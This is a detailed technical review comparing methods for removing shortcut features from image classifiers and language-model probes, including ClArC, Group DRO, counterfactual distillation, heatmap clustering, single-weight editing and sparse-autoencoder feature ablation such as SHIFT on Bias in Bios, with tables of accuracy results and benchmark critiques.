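One test used knee X-rays, with arthritis as the label and a hospital's "L" or "R" tag as the shortcut. The tag appeared on 50% of the healthy knees in the training set and 2.5% of the arthritic ones. Selecting confident predictions helped find the tag, which appeared in 56% of the selected images, compared with 25% of a random sample. Koebler and colleagues also tried two other models as the reader. The last column gives the average and standard deviation over seven runs.

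| Reader | Regions marked irrelevant that contained part of a tag | Gain in worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 42% | 9 ± 2 points |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 16 ± 6 points |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 20 ± 9 points |

Gains were larger when the model reading the heatmaps was more accurate, though the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5 is small compared with the variation between runs. GPT-4o-mini helped even though most of the regions it marked contained no tag, so some of the benefit may not depend on reading the heatmap correctly.

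The researchers also replaced the heatmap's regions with ones from Segment Anything, which outlines objects without using the classifier. GPT-4o's verdicts were just as accurate, but the gain fell from 16 to 11 points because Segment Anything often put the tag and the knee in the same region. Much of the improvement therefore did not require a heatmap, although the classifier's confidence still determined which images to use.

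On skin images, where coloured bandages were the shortcut, GPT-4o marked nearly everything outside the lesion as irrelevant, whether or not there was a bandage. Correcting the model with these masks improved worst-group accuracy without lowering average group accuracy. But the correction came from knowing that only the lesion matters, and a developer could have made similar masks by outlining the lesion in each image.

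In a survey, 18 people with a data science background and some familiarity with medical imaging agreed with the model's choice of irrelevant regions 88% of the time. The expert's main task is to describe what defines each class. Koebler and colleagues acknowledge that this can be hard for someone who recognises a disease by intuition.

Penalising pixels also has limits that a better reader wouldn't remove. Anders and colleagues point out that researchers have manipulated networks to produce arbitrary heatmaps while making the same predictions, so a cleaner heatmap doesn't guarantee that the model has stopped using a feature. A mask is useful only if the shortcut occupies its own part of the image. When Dreyer and colleagues applied the same kind of penalty to the X-rays with added brightness, the mask had to cover the whole image, and accuracy on the brightened images stayed at 49.8%.

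## Direct comparisons on image classifiers

Dreyer and colleagues compared versions of ClArC only with one another, so their results can't show whether a developer would have done as well by using Group DRO or training a new last layer. In April 2026, Delzer and Bender compared methods with and without interpretability on the same networks. They included two methods that the large independent benchmarks had not covered: right-reason ClArC, which penalises a network for responding to a shortcut direction, and counterfactual distillation, which adds edited images labelled by a teacher.

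### Eight minority images

The comparison uses five datasets, each with two classes and one known shortcut:

| Dataset | Task | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Is the small square dark or bright? | Brightness of the background |
| Smiling (from CelebA) | Is the person smiling? | Opacity of an added watermark |
| Blond (from CelebA) | Is the person blond? | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Does the tissue contain a tumour? | Stain colours of two hospitals |
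| Follicles | Is the follicle primordial or growing? | Size of the follicle |

Every dataset except Follicles comes in two versions, which makes nine test cases. In the symmetric version, the shortcut matches the label in 98% of the images of each class, so there are two minority groups. In the asymmetric version, one class is evenly split and the other is split 98 to 2, so there is only one minority group. Each version has 800 training images and 200 validation images, which leaves 8 images per minority group for training and 2 for tuning. Follicles has 1,507 images in all, with 93 training images in its smallest group.

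Delzer and Bender deliberately keep the data scarce. Waterbirds has 56 images of waterbirds on land for training and another 133 for tuning, and they argue that developers in fields such as medicine often have far fewer. Their test sets are large, except the one for Follicles, which has about 150 images.

Each of the nine cases had one ResNet-18, trained from random weights, and every correction for that case started from it. Most of these networks had memorised their training images. The one for symmetric Squares classified every training image correctly and scored 97.5% on the validation set, but 1.8% on the worst test group.

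### The scores

The table shows average group accuracy on the test sets. Methods that need group labels were given the true ones. The last two rows are means over the nine cases.

| Case | Uncorrected | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining | Counterfactual distillation | Right-reason ClArC | Projective ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 61.3 | 52.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 |
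| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 77.1 | 73.9 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 56.3 | 57.5 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 64.0 | 58.2 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 73.0 | 73.1 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 77.2 | 76.9 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 72.6 | 63.2 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.0 | 81.8 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 |
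| Follicles | 72.5 | 79.2 | 82.7 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 |
| Mean average group accuracy | 64.7 | 71.3 | 68.8 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 75.2 |
| Mean worst-group accuracy | 22.3 | 48.4 | 35.8 | 63.4 | 60.5 | 47.9 |

Counterfactual distillation had the highest average group accuracy in six of the nine cases, right-reason ClArC in two, and last-layer retraining in the remaining case, asymmetric Camelyon17. The 1.2-point lead on Follicles is too small to mean much, since it could be due to one or two test images.

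The results are closer on worst-group accuracy. Counterfactual distillation came first in four cases, right-reason ClArC in three, and Group DRO and last-layer retraining in one each. On average, Group DRO did slightly better than projective ClArC. Delzer and Bender chose the settings of every method except counterfactual distillation by average group accuracy. That doesn't quite suit Group DRO, which optimizes for the worst group.

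The choice of measure also affects which methods appear to work on Blond. Right-reason ClArC raised worst-group accuracy from 38.2% to 55.8% on the symmetric version and from 40.6% to 66.1% on the asymmetric one, about as much as counterfactual distillation, which reached 52.1% and 67.9%. Delzer and Bender conclude that only counterfactual distillation substantially improved the networks on Blond, but they base this on average group accuracy.

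The usual order was reversed on Asymmetric Camelyon17, where group DRO had the best worst-group accuracy, at 75.6%, and counterfactual distillation lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. The researchers looked through the edited tissue images to find out why. As intended, some edits seemed to change the cells and others mainly the colour, and nothing looked wrong. But without training in pathology, the researchers couldn't tell whether a given edit had turned healthy tissue into a tumour, so they had no clear way to fix the problem. The method's explanations are pictures that a person is supposed to be able to check, but checking them on this dataset would require a pathologist.

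### How fair was the contest?

The cleanest comparison is between ClArC and Group DRO, because both had the same group labels for the same images. Right-reason ClArC had higher average group accuracy than Group DRO in eight of nine cases, with a mean lead of 7.6 points. Projective ClArC led Group DRO by 3.9 points on average, but almost all of that lead came from three of the nine cases, the two Squares cases and symmetric Smiling.

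The labels came with the datasets, so nobody had to read an explanation. Right-reason ClArC's better results therefore support changing how a network uses its internal activations, which a developer can do without understanding them.

The two methods were also tuned by different amounts. For Group DRO, Delzer and Bender tried five strengths of the penalty on large parameters. For right-reason ClArC, they searched over layers, ways of computing the direction, forms of the penalty, and penalty strengths from 0.1 to 10 million. A larger search can find better settings, but it can also find settings that score well by luck. With two validation images per minority group, misclassifying one more of these images lowers average group accuracy by 12.5 points. A network that classifies only 30% of a minority group correctly still has a 9% chance of getting both images right, so a search over dozens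 of settings will probably turn up a few such networks.

This made the ClArC scores erratic. On Follicles, the projective version scored 76.6% with the settings that did best in validation. Computing the direction with the covariance method and changing nothing else would have given 81.1%. On asymmetric Blond, inserting the projection after the first layer worked best in validation, but inserting it after the sixth worked best on the test set. Small changes to right-reason ClArC's settings could alter its accuracy drastically, and settings that worked well on one dataset didn't work well on another.

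Group DRO had another disadvantage. Developers normally use it to train a network from the start, but Delzer and Bender applied it to networks that had already learned the shortcut, so that all methods would have the same starting point. Most of these networks already fitted their minority images, which left Group DRO little loss to reduce. It often needed several hundred passes through the data, and sometimes over a thousand. The experiment doesn't show how well it would have done when training a network from the start.

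Delzer and Bender tested last-layer retraining under the least favorable conditions of any method. It was designed for held-out data, but reserving some would have left fewer images for training the original networks, so they reused 8 training images per group, or 32 in total, in every case except Follicles. They also continued training the existing last layer without a penalty, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues fit a new one with a penalty.

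In most cases the network already classified all 32 images correctly, and such images barely change the weights. In logistic regression, an example's effect on the weights is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class. The effect is 500 times smaller at p = 0.999 than at p = 0.5. Follicles was the exception. It had 372 images, and the network initially classified 81.6% of them correctly. Last-layer retraining gained 10.2 points on Follicles, compared with an average of 3.4 in the other eight cases.

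Counterfactual distillation also changed only the last layer in these experiments. On symmetric Squares it reached 94.5%, while last-layer retraining reached 52.1% on the same frozen features. The final features therefore contained enough information about the square, although Delzer and Bender suggest that retraining did badly on Squares partly because brightness is easier to separate in earlier layers. The main difference seems to have been the data used to fit the last layer.

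Those data depended on a teacher network with information that the other methods lacked, because it had been trained on a version of the dataset with equal groups. It labelled four edited images for every training and validation image, or about 4,000 per case, and a human expert in its place would have to do the same. Delzer and Bender assume that an expert could classify such images accurately, which is reasonable for smiles and blond hair. Still, a fairer test would give Group DRO a similar number of new images labelled by the same teacher. Counterfactual distillation also avoided tuning on two images per minority group, because it used the teacher's labels to decide when to stop.

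Bender co-wrote the comparison and was first author of the 2023 paper that introduced counterfactual distillation. On symmetric Camelyon17, the scores before and after distillation (55.3% and 78.7%) are identical to those Bender and colleagues published in 2025, so that result doesn't appear to be a new replication. However, the researchers report that the method failed on asymmetric Camelyon17, and they describe their scores as indicating trends, not a definitive ranking.

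### Group labels from heatmaps

A developer who doesn't know the shortcut has no group labels for ClArC, Group DRO or last-layer retraining. Delzer and Bender therefore repeated the experiments with labels from SpRAy's heatmap clusters. The table shows how many of the images that SpRAy assigned to a minority group belonged there. Symmetric cases and Follicles have two minority groups.

| Case | Correct minority labels |
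|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 10 of 10 and 9 of 11 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 9 of 9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 6 of 30 and 7 of 12 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | No usable labels |
| Blond, both versions | No usable labels |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 8 of 11 in one class, no usable labels in the other |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 9 of 11 |
| Follicles | 70 of 92 and 92 of 145 |

SpRAy gave usable labels in five of the nine cases. On Blond, the clusters often followed the colour of the background instead of gender. The background may have been a second shortcut that arose by chance when the researchers drew a small sample. Gender is also hard to cluster because a network can recognise it from many smaller features, such as beards, make-up and hairstyles, and ten blond men may not share a consistent pattern.

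Cluster quality depended on whether heatmaps were similar within a group and different between groups. Some heatmaps of faces were easy for a person to interpret but still gave poor clusters, while less readable heatmaps of Squares often gave good ones.

Across the five usable cases, SpRAy labels lowered mean average group accuracy from 79.1% to 75.8% for right-reason ClArC, from 69.6% to 65.7% for last-layer retraining, and from 71.0% to 70.2% for group DRO. Counterfactual distillation, which uses no group labels, averaged 85.0% on the same cases.

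The Squares results give a rough idea of how much luck affects all these scores. SpRAy's labels there were almost the same as the true ones, so both should have led to similar scores. But on the symmetric version, right-reason ClArC scored 86.8% with SpRAy's labels and 79.6% with the true ones, and on the asymmetric version, projective ClArC scored 76.2% with SpRAy's labels and 85.2% with the true ones. A lead of less than about nine points in a single case is therefore weak evidence. Right-reason ClArC's lead over Group DRO is more convincing because it recurs in eight cases.

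Much of the harm from wrong labels came during tuning. On symmetric Smiling, right-reason ClArC scored 68.7% with the true labels and 57.0% with SpRAy labels. One of the 20 settings that scored best in validation with SpRAy labels would have nearly matched the true-label score. The shortcut direction was good enough, but the mislabelled validation images led the researchers to choose a worse network.

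### Heatmap clusters with more data

ExMap clusters heatmaps much as SpRAy does, and it reached 84.4% worst-group accuracy on CelebA, with the same task and shortcut as Blond. Chakraborty and colleagues had a validation set of 19,867 images, including 182 blond men, and a larger network pretrained on ImageNet, while the SpRAy test had ten blond men and a network trained from scratch. ExMap's clusters also may not need to match gender closely, because they only have to make the retraining data more balanced.

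Chakraborty and colleagues also tested ExMap on coloured digits and on UrbanCars, a set of artificial images that show a city car or country car with a background and another object. Either the background or the object can be the shortcut. All three corrections in the table retrain the last layer, but they get their group labels from different sources.

| Worst-group accuracy | Coloured digits | UrbanCars, background | UrbanCars, object |
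|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 39.6% | 55.6% | 50.8% |
| Clustered features (GEORGE) | 71.7% | 69.1% | 76.9% |
| Clustered heatmaps (ExMap) | 72.5% | 71.4% | 79.2% |
| True group labels | 74.2% | 77.5% | 84.7% |

Clustering heatmaps beat clustering features by 0.8 to 2.3 points, and true labels beat both. Heatmaps had a much larger advantage when both shortcuts were present at once. When the background and object were both unusual for the type of car, accuracy after ordinary training was 69.0 points below average. Clustering features reduced this gap to 63.4 points, and clustering heatmaps reduced it to 30.7.

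That is slightly better than the 33.2-point drop after last-layer retraining with true labels for the background alone. Retraining with those labels also increased reliance on the other shortcut, since the drop for an unusual object rose from 14.2 points to 29.2. With true labels for both shortcuts, the drop when both were unusual was 14.2 points. Heatmaps can therefore help a developer who knows about only one of two shortcuts, even if nobody looks at the heatmaps.

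ExMap also scored 78.5% on Waterbirds test images with the backgrounds removed, compared with 73.2% for feature clustering. But about 78% of the test images show landbirds, so a classifier that always predicted "landbird" would have done about as well as ExMap.

### Editing one weight

Some corrections change very little of a network. Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, changed one last-layer weight per class:

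1. Copy the network and train the copy's last layer to recognise the shortcut, such as water or land.
2. Score every connection in that layer by how strongly it responds to the shortcut and how much it affects the classification.
3. Find the highest-scoring connection and edit the corresponding weight in the original network.

If w is the list of weights for a class and w_j is the selected weight, the full edit replaces w_j with

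−(‖w‖² − w_j² + 1) / w_j

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. This makes the new decision boundary perpendicular to the old one. With weights of 2 and 1, for example, editing the first changes it from 2 to −1. A full edit can also damage the core feature, so the researchers moved the weight only part of the way.

The table compares the resulting worst-group accuracy with that of other methods. The scores are those Hakemi and colleagues list, except for the two clustering methods.

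| Method | Information about the shortcut | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Group labels for training and validation | 91.4% | 88.9% | 66.0% |
| Last-layer retraining | Group labels for validation | 92.9% | 88.3% | 72.8% |
| Clustered features (GEORGE) | None | 91.7% | 83.3% | – |
| Clustered heatmaps (ExMap) | None | 92.5% | 84.4% | – |
| Single-weight editing | Labelled examples of the shortcut | 93.2% | 84.9% | 78.3% |

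Single-weight editing did best on Waterbirds and MetaShift but fell behind both behavioural training and last-layer retraining on CelebA. Hakemi and colleagues place it among the methods that need no group annotations, because it can use any data that show the shortcut. But for CelebA, they trained the copy on gender labels for 202,599 images, the size of the entire dataset including test images. Together with the dataset's hair-colour labels, these identify every image's group. They also chose the strength of the edit using worst-group accuracy, which requires knowing the groups.

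A formula selects which weight to edit, so no one has to know what that weight does. The researchers used heatmaps only afterwards, to illustrate that the network's attention had moved to the bird or the hair. The results of this representation-level method show that even a very precise correction doesn't require understanding the network's internals.

### Switching off features in CLIP

Sparse autoencoders are meant to make a network's internals easier to understand. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, used them to split the 768 activations in a layer of CLIP into 49,152 features. They divided the training images by whether the shortcut was present, selected the features that were more active when it was, and set those features to zero. The selection used shortcut labels and a threshold tuned on validation data. It didn't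 depend on anyone's judgement, although people could look at the images that most activated each feature, and these did show blond hair or water.

The task on CelebA was to predict gender, with blond hair as the shortcut, which reverses the usual setup. CLIP classified images by comparing them with a written description of each class, without any training on the task. The "relaxed" column allows accuracy in the other groups to drop by up to 4%.

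| Worst-group accuracy | Unchanged CLIP | Features off, strict | Features off, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 77.8% | 81.1% | 86.7% |
| Waterbirds | 22.4% | 24.6% | 36.6% |

Switching off random features made almost no difference. Switching off CLIP's original neurons, selected in the same way, gave at most 80.6% on CelebA and had no effect on Waterbirds. The autoencoder therefore isolated the shortcuts better than individual neurons did. However, the method's 36.6% on Waterbirds is still worse than guessing. Joseph and colleagues also didn't compare it with Group DRO or last-layer retraining, and the scores in the previous table aren't directly comparable because they come from networks trained on the task.

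Their experiment with misleading text does have an outside baseline, Defense-Prefix. CLIP can misclassify a photograph if someone writes the name of another object on it. Defense-Prefix learns an extra token to insert before each class name, and nobody has to interpret the token. On three test sets, it raised accuracy from 66%, 63% and 54% to 73%, 66% and 83%. Switching off 495 autoencoder features instead gave 72%, 67% and 79%, and using both defences gave 73%, 67% and 88%. The two were about equally good, and combining them improved on the better one only on the third set.

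### What decides the ranking

The choice between these methods matters little when there are plenty of minority examples. In the comparison with single-weight editing on Waterbirds, the methods scored within two points of each other, although some use group labels and others use heatmaps. With eight minority images, average group accuracy on symmetric Squares ranged from 52% to 94%. Reweighting or resampling eight images gives a network no new information about the rest of the group, so a method that creates new minority images has a clear advantage, provided someone can label them correctly.

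The information given to each method explains much of the remaining difference. Counterfactual distillation benefited from thousands of judgements by an unbiased teacher. But when ClArC and Group DRO used the same labels, the best version of ClArC still scored several points higher, so changing a model's internals directly seems to help when data are scarce. On CelebA, which had more minority examples, the methods with true group labels did better than those that clustered heatmaps or features.

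Working on a direction in the activations has less of an advantage when the shortcut is complex. Right-reason ClArC raised average group accuracy by 28.5 and 24.3 points on Squares, where the shortcut was brightness, but by only 1.8 and 2.4 points on Blond, where it was gender. A direction estimated from eight blond men may miss much of what the network uses to recognise men. SpRAy also worked best on Squares and failed on Blond, so in these experiments reading heatmaps was most reliable for a shortcut that a person could easily have spotted in the images themselves.

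## A language-model test case: switching off features or deleting words

Joseph and colleagues used a formula to choose which autoencoder features to switch off in CLIP. In SHIFT (spurious human-interpretable feature trimming), an earlier method for language models, a person examines the features and chooses. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) tested SHIFT on a task whose training data contain no counterexamples to the shortcut. SHIFT matched the average accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data. Critics later found that deleting "she", "he" and similar words could work about as well.

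### Reading 67 features

The task comes from Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies labeled by profession and gender. Marks and colleagues kept only nurses and professors. In their training set every nurse is a woman and every professor is a man, so a classifier that detects profession and one that detects gender make the same predictions on all the training data. The test set has equal numbers of male nurses, female nurses, male professors and female professors. Group DRO and subsampling can't help because the training set has no male nurses or female professors.

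Pythia-70M, a small language model with six layers, processes each biography. The researchers average its activations over all the words and fit a linear classifier, or probe, to the result. They used the activations from layer 4, the second-to-last layer (the numbering starts at 0). SHIFT then takes five steps:

1. Use sparse autoencoders to write the activations at each point in the network as x = Σ f_i v_i + b + ε. Here v_i is the direction of feature i, f_i is how active the feature is, b is a constant, and ε is whatever the autoencoder fails to capture.
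2. Estimate how much the classifier's loss on the training biographies would change if f_i were zero. Testing every feature separately would take too long, so the researchers approximate this from gradients and keep the features with large effects.
3. Have a person judge whether each remaining feature is relevant to the task. The person sees passages that activate the feature strongly, and the words whose probabilities change most when it is off.
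4. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
5. Optionally, retrain the probe on the same biased biographies with those features still off.

Suppose one feature responds to "she" with f = 3 and another responds to nursing terms with f = 2. Switching off the first removes 3v₁ from the activations and leaves 2v₂ in place.

Step 2 left 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession. One of the 55 responded to female-related words in biographies of women and made words such as "husband" and "née" more likely. The features they kept included one that responded to "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse).

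The table gives results on the balanced test set. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, counting "nurse" as female and "professor" as male, so 50% is ideal.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
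| 55 features chosen using balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen using balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The accuracy on male nurses and female professors combined can also be calculated from the first two columns. An answer matches either the profession or the gender for these people, and both or neither for everyone else, so the two columns add up to 50% plus the accuracy on female nurses and male professors. This implies that accuracy on male nurses and female professors rose from about 24% to 84% with SHIFT, and to 91% after retraining.

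The person's judgement clearly contributed to this result. Choosing 55 features by their measured effect on gender predictions instead gave the same average accuracy but a lower worst-group accuracy. That method also requires labelled counterexamples. The autoencoder mattered too, because Marks and colleagues could interpret essentially none of the individual neurons. Human raters gave the features for this task an average interpretability score of 81.5 out of 100, compared with 36.0 for the corresponding neurons. The raters were machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety, so other people might find the features harder to interpret.

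The concept bottleneck is the only rival method in the table that works from the biased data alone. It compares each biography's activations with those for 20 keywords, such as "hospital" and "tenure", and fits a classifier to the 20 similarities. To use it, someone has to know which concepts matter for the task, but they don't have to identify the shortcut or read any features.

In a repeat of the experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a larger model, the results depended heavily on retraining the probe. Switching off 43 of 46 features raised overall accuracy from 67.7% to 76.0%, with worst-group accuracy at 50.0%, because the edit also damaged information about profession. Retraining the probe raised overall accuracy to 95.0% and worst-group accuracy to 92.9%, almost the same as training on balanced data. The concept bottleneck reached 90.2% overall and 86.7% for the worst group.

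### Deleting the gendered words

A post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, argued that Bias in Bios is too easy a test to show that sparse autoencoders are useful. The critics removed pronouns, possessive pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies, then trained an ordinary probe on the biased set, without having to interpret any features. They also repeated SHIFT with only some of the 55 features switched off.

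Ten of those features came from the autoencoder at the embedding, the stage before layer 0. The model has not yet combined information from different words at that stage, so a feature can respond only to the current word (or piece of a word). Switching off a feature for "she" there is very close to deleting "she" from the text.

| Correction | Layer the probe uses | Accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
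| SHIFT, all 55 features | 4 | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, only the 10 embedding features | 4 | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| SHIFT, only the other 45 features | 4 | 84% | 58.5% |
| SHIFT, all 55 features, with retraining | 4 | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Gendered words deleted | 4 | 86.5% | – |
| Gendered words deleted | 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |

Switching off the ten word-level features produced most of SHIFT's improvement before retraining, and more than switching off the other 45 combined. This fits the original feature diagram, in which Marks and colleagues noted that many features simply detect gendered pronouns or names.

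Word deletion matched SHIFT only with a probe on layer 1. With a probe on layer 4, it scored 6.6 points lower than SHIFT with retraining, probably because it left in first names and words such as "mother", which later layers can use to infer someone's gender. A developer who had only the biased biographies couldn't have measured which layer was better, since that requires some biographies of male nurses or female professors.

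Even so, the critics' main point holds. Using a different language model, they deleted the gendered words and trained a probe directly on the embeddings. It reached 92.7%, compared with 89% for a probe trained on balanced data at the same stage. A feature-reading method has little chance to show an advantage on a task that a classifier can solve by averaging separate words.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues had already found a similar pattern in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024). Switching off features at the embedding alone raised accuracy from 59% to 86%, and switching them off only in layers 0 to 4 raised it to 84%. But switching off features in a single autoencoder of a newer design, at layer 4, raised it to 90%. SHIFT therefore doesn't need access to the embedding. The features it removes at layer 4 may still mostly record that a gendered word appeared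 earlier in the text, and the accuracy figures can't show whether they do.

### What SHIFT can still claim

In a detailed reply, a commenter agreed with the criticism but distinguished between whether SHIFT works as intended and whether it beats simpler methods. SHIFT did work as intended, though it could have failed, for instance if switching off the features had left enough information about gender for the retrained probe to find again. But it doesn't beat simpler methods on this task.

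Defenders of SHIFT might argue that it will succeed on harder tasks where word deletion fails. The commenter thought this possible but far from certain, because SHIFT could fail on the same tasks if it worked here only by, in effect, deleting words. The commenter considered the results without embedding features very weak evidence against this possibility, and suggested comparing the two methods directly on a harder dataset, such as product reviews.

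SHIFT has one advantage over word deletion, which is that it can expose a shortcut nobody has named. A developer must already suspect gender to delete the gendered words. In SHIFT, a person judges only whether each feature is relevant to being a nurse or a professor, so they would reject a feature for "she" even if nobody had thought about gender beforehand.

The experiment gives only limited support for this advantage, because the researchers already knew the shortcut when they judged the features. Someone could probably also have found the shortcut by listing the words that best separate the two professions in the training set, where "she" and "he" would be near the top. One of SHIFT's developers doubts that interpretability is useful for discovering this kind of shortcut, but is impressed that SHIFT can remove a known shortcut without any labelled data that separate it from the task. The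 developer knew of only one other technique that could do this, concept bottlenecks.

People also disagree about what data SHIFT needs. The passages that people read in step 3 came from the Pile, a large collection of general text, which presumably mentions some male nurses and female professors. Another commenter suspected that SHIFT depends on such text to show what each feature means. A developer replied that people could probably have interpreted the features about as well from the biased biographies alone. The experiment didn't test this.

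### Turning SHIFT into a score

Karvonen and colleagues turned SHIFT into an automatic test of autoencoders, the spurious-correlation-removal score:

S = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

A_base is the biased classifier's accuracy on balanced data, A_abl is its accuracy with the chosen features switched off, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained for the intended task without the bias. The score is 0 if accuracy doesn't improve and 1 if it reaches A_oracle. The original SHIFT result without retraining would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86. Deleting words and using layer 4 would score about 0.79.

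In one version of the test, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaces the human judge. It sees five passages that activate a feature and five words that the feature makes more likely, then rates from 0 to 4 how closely the feature relates to each concept. It agreed moderately with human labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

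A faster version doesn't read the features at all. It trains a second probe to predict the shortcut, here gender, and gives each feature the score

(d · P) × (mean activation with the shortcut − mean activation without it)

where d is the feature's direction and P is the list of the gender probe's weights. A feature scores highly if it pushes the probe towards one gender and is also more active in that gender's biographies. The test switches off the N features with the highest scores. This version needs gender labels and no interpretation, so it is a representation-level method. The language model's judgements also made only a modest difference to how the autoencoders compared, since scores before and after filtering the features with it had a correlation of 0.81.

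Karvonen and colleagues added a dataset of Amazon reviews, in which product category and the reviewer's opinion replace profession and gender. They also found that biased classifiers don't always rely mainly on the feature that people worry about. On Gemma-2-2B the probes relied mainly on profession, so they reversed the task and removed profession to help the probes classify gender. For nurses and professors, the best result was an increase in gender accuracy from 64% to 83%.

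These experiments compare autoencoders with one another. They include no behavioural baseline because the researchers wanted to measure progress in autoencoders, not to improve on other ways of removing concepts. The score later became part of *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of autoencoder tests.

Later work shows how much the scores depend on the set-up. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) combined eight autoencoders, each trained on what the previous ones had failed to capture. With 20 features switched off in Pythia-70M, the combination scored 0.066 on professors and nurses, closing less than 7% of the gap. One large autoencoder of the same total size scored 0.047, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap. The study has no baseline other than autoencoders.

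In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) concludes that researchers shouldn't use the score to evaluate autoencoders. With ten features switched off, a standard autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B averaged 0.174, and a difference between two single runs would have to be at least 0.031 to be reliable. With 500 features switched off, scores fell as the autoencoders trained. Chanin also built artificial activations from known features to check how well each autoencoder recovered them. Autoencoders that recovered the features better tended to score worse when the test switched off many features.

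A score that falls during training weakens the case for treating shortcut removal as evidence of legible internals. If a barely trained autoencoder can remove a shortcut better than a fully trained one, removal doesn't require features that correspond to clear concepts. Switching off enough directions that overlap with gender may be sufficient.

### Later corrections that use features

Concept ablation fine-tuning (Casademunt et al., 2025) applies the idea behind SHIFT during training. The developer uses an interpretability tool to find activation directions that represent unwanted concepts, then removes those directions with a projection similar to P-ClArC's while the model trains on new data. The Alignment Forum critics counted this among several promising follow-ups to SHIFT that use more complex datasets, but still considered the settings fairly artificial.

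Researchers still use Bias in Bios as a test. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduced CircuitLasso, a faster way to choose which features a person should read. It fits a linear classifier to the autoencoder features from one layer, with the same kind of penalty as deep feature reweighting, so most weights end up at or near zero. A person then looks through the features with the largest weights and switches off those related to gender. On Gemma-2-9B, the computation took 125 seconds with retraining, compared with 1,056 seconds for SHIFT. Neither figure includes the time spent reading features.

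| Worst-group accuracy | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 24.4% | 4.1% | 23.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 67.7% | 86.8% | 91.5% |
| Sparse probe on autoencoder features | 70.0% | 87.5% | 91.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 89.0% | 92.4% | 90.3% |
| CircuitLasso with retraining | 88.7% | 92.9% | 91.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 91.4% | 91.7% | 90.5% |

On Pythia-70M, SHIFT with retraining beat the concept bottleneck by 21 points. On Gemma-2-9B, the concept bottleneck did slightly better than SHIFT and tied with CircuitLasso. In a large enough model, naming the relevant concepts seems to work as well on this task as searching dozens of features for irrelevant ones. Yin and colleagues did not test word deletion, although the Alignment Forum post had shown that it works well on the same dataset. Among the studies of SHIFT and its successors described above,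 only that post included a strong behavioural baseline.

Switching off features might be more useful than deleting words when a model still needs the information in those words. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2026) switched off features in Gemma-2-9B to reduce stereotypes about the professions of people of different races and genders. The model could still recognise the demographic associations of names, which it could not do if the names were deleted from its input. But the method of choosing features mattered. Switching off features chosen by their effect on the output reduced stereotypes about professions but increased the overall bias in tasks about education.

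### Autoencoder probes against ordinary probes

If autoencoder features represent separate concepts, a probe that uses only a few of them might avoid shortcuts better than an ordinary probe, which uses all the raw activations. Researchers can test this by training both probes on the same labelled examples. The ordinary probe is a strong baseline, though it uses the model's internal representations rather than its behaviour.

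*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) is a case study of this comparison. Chanin places it among recent work that casts doubt on autoencoders because of how they compare with supervised baselines. A version of its test, which covers 113 datasets, was the most reliable autoencoder benchmark in Chanin's audit. Benchmark noise is therefore less likely to explain the disappointing results here than it is to explain the spurious-correlation-removal score.

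Autoencoder probes also performed poorly on artificial data in *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), which generated activations by adding together known feature directions. Every concept had a clean direction by design, so at least part of the problem seems to lie in how autoencoders learn features, and better training methods might reduce it.

Researchers disagree about what the probing results imply. One researcher, who had tested autoencoder probes on data unlike their training data, argued that the probes should have worked better if autoencoders gave a complete and crisp division into concepts. Marks, first author of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, expects that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce probes that generalise much better than ordinary ones.

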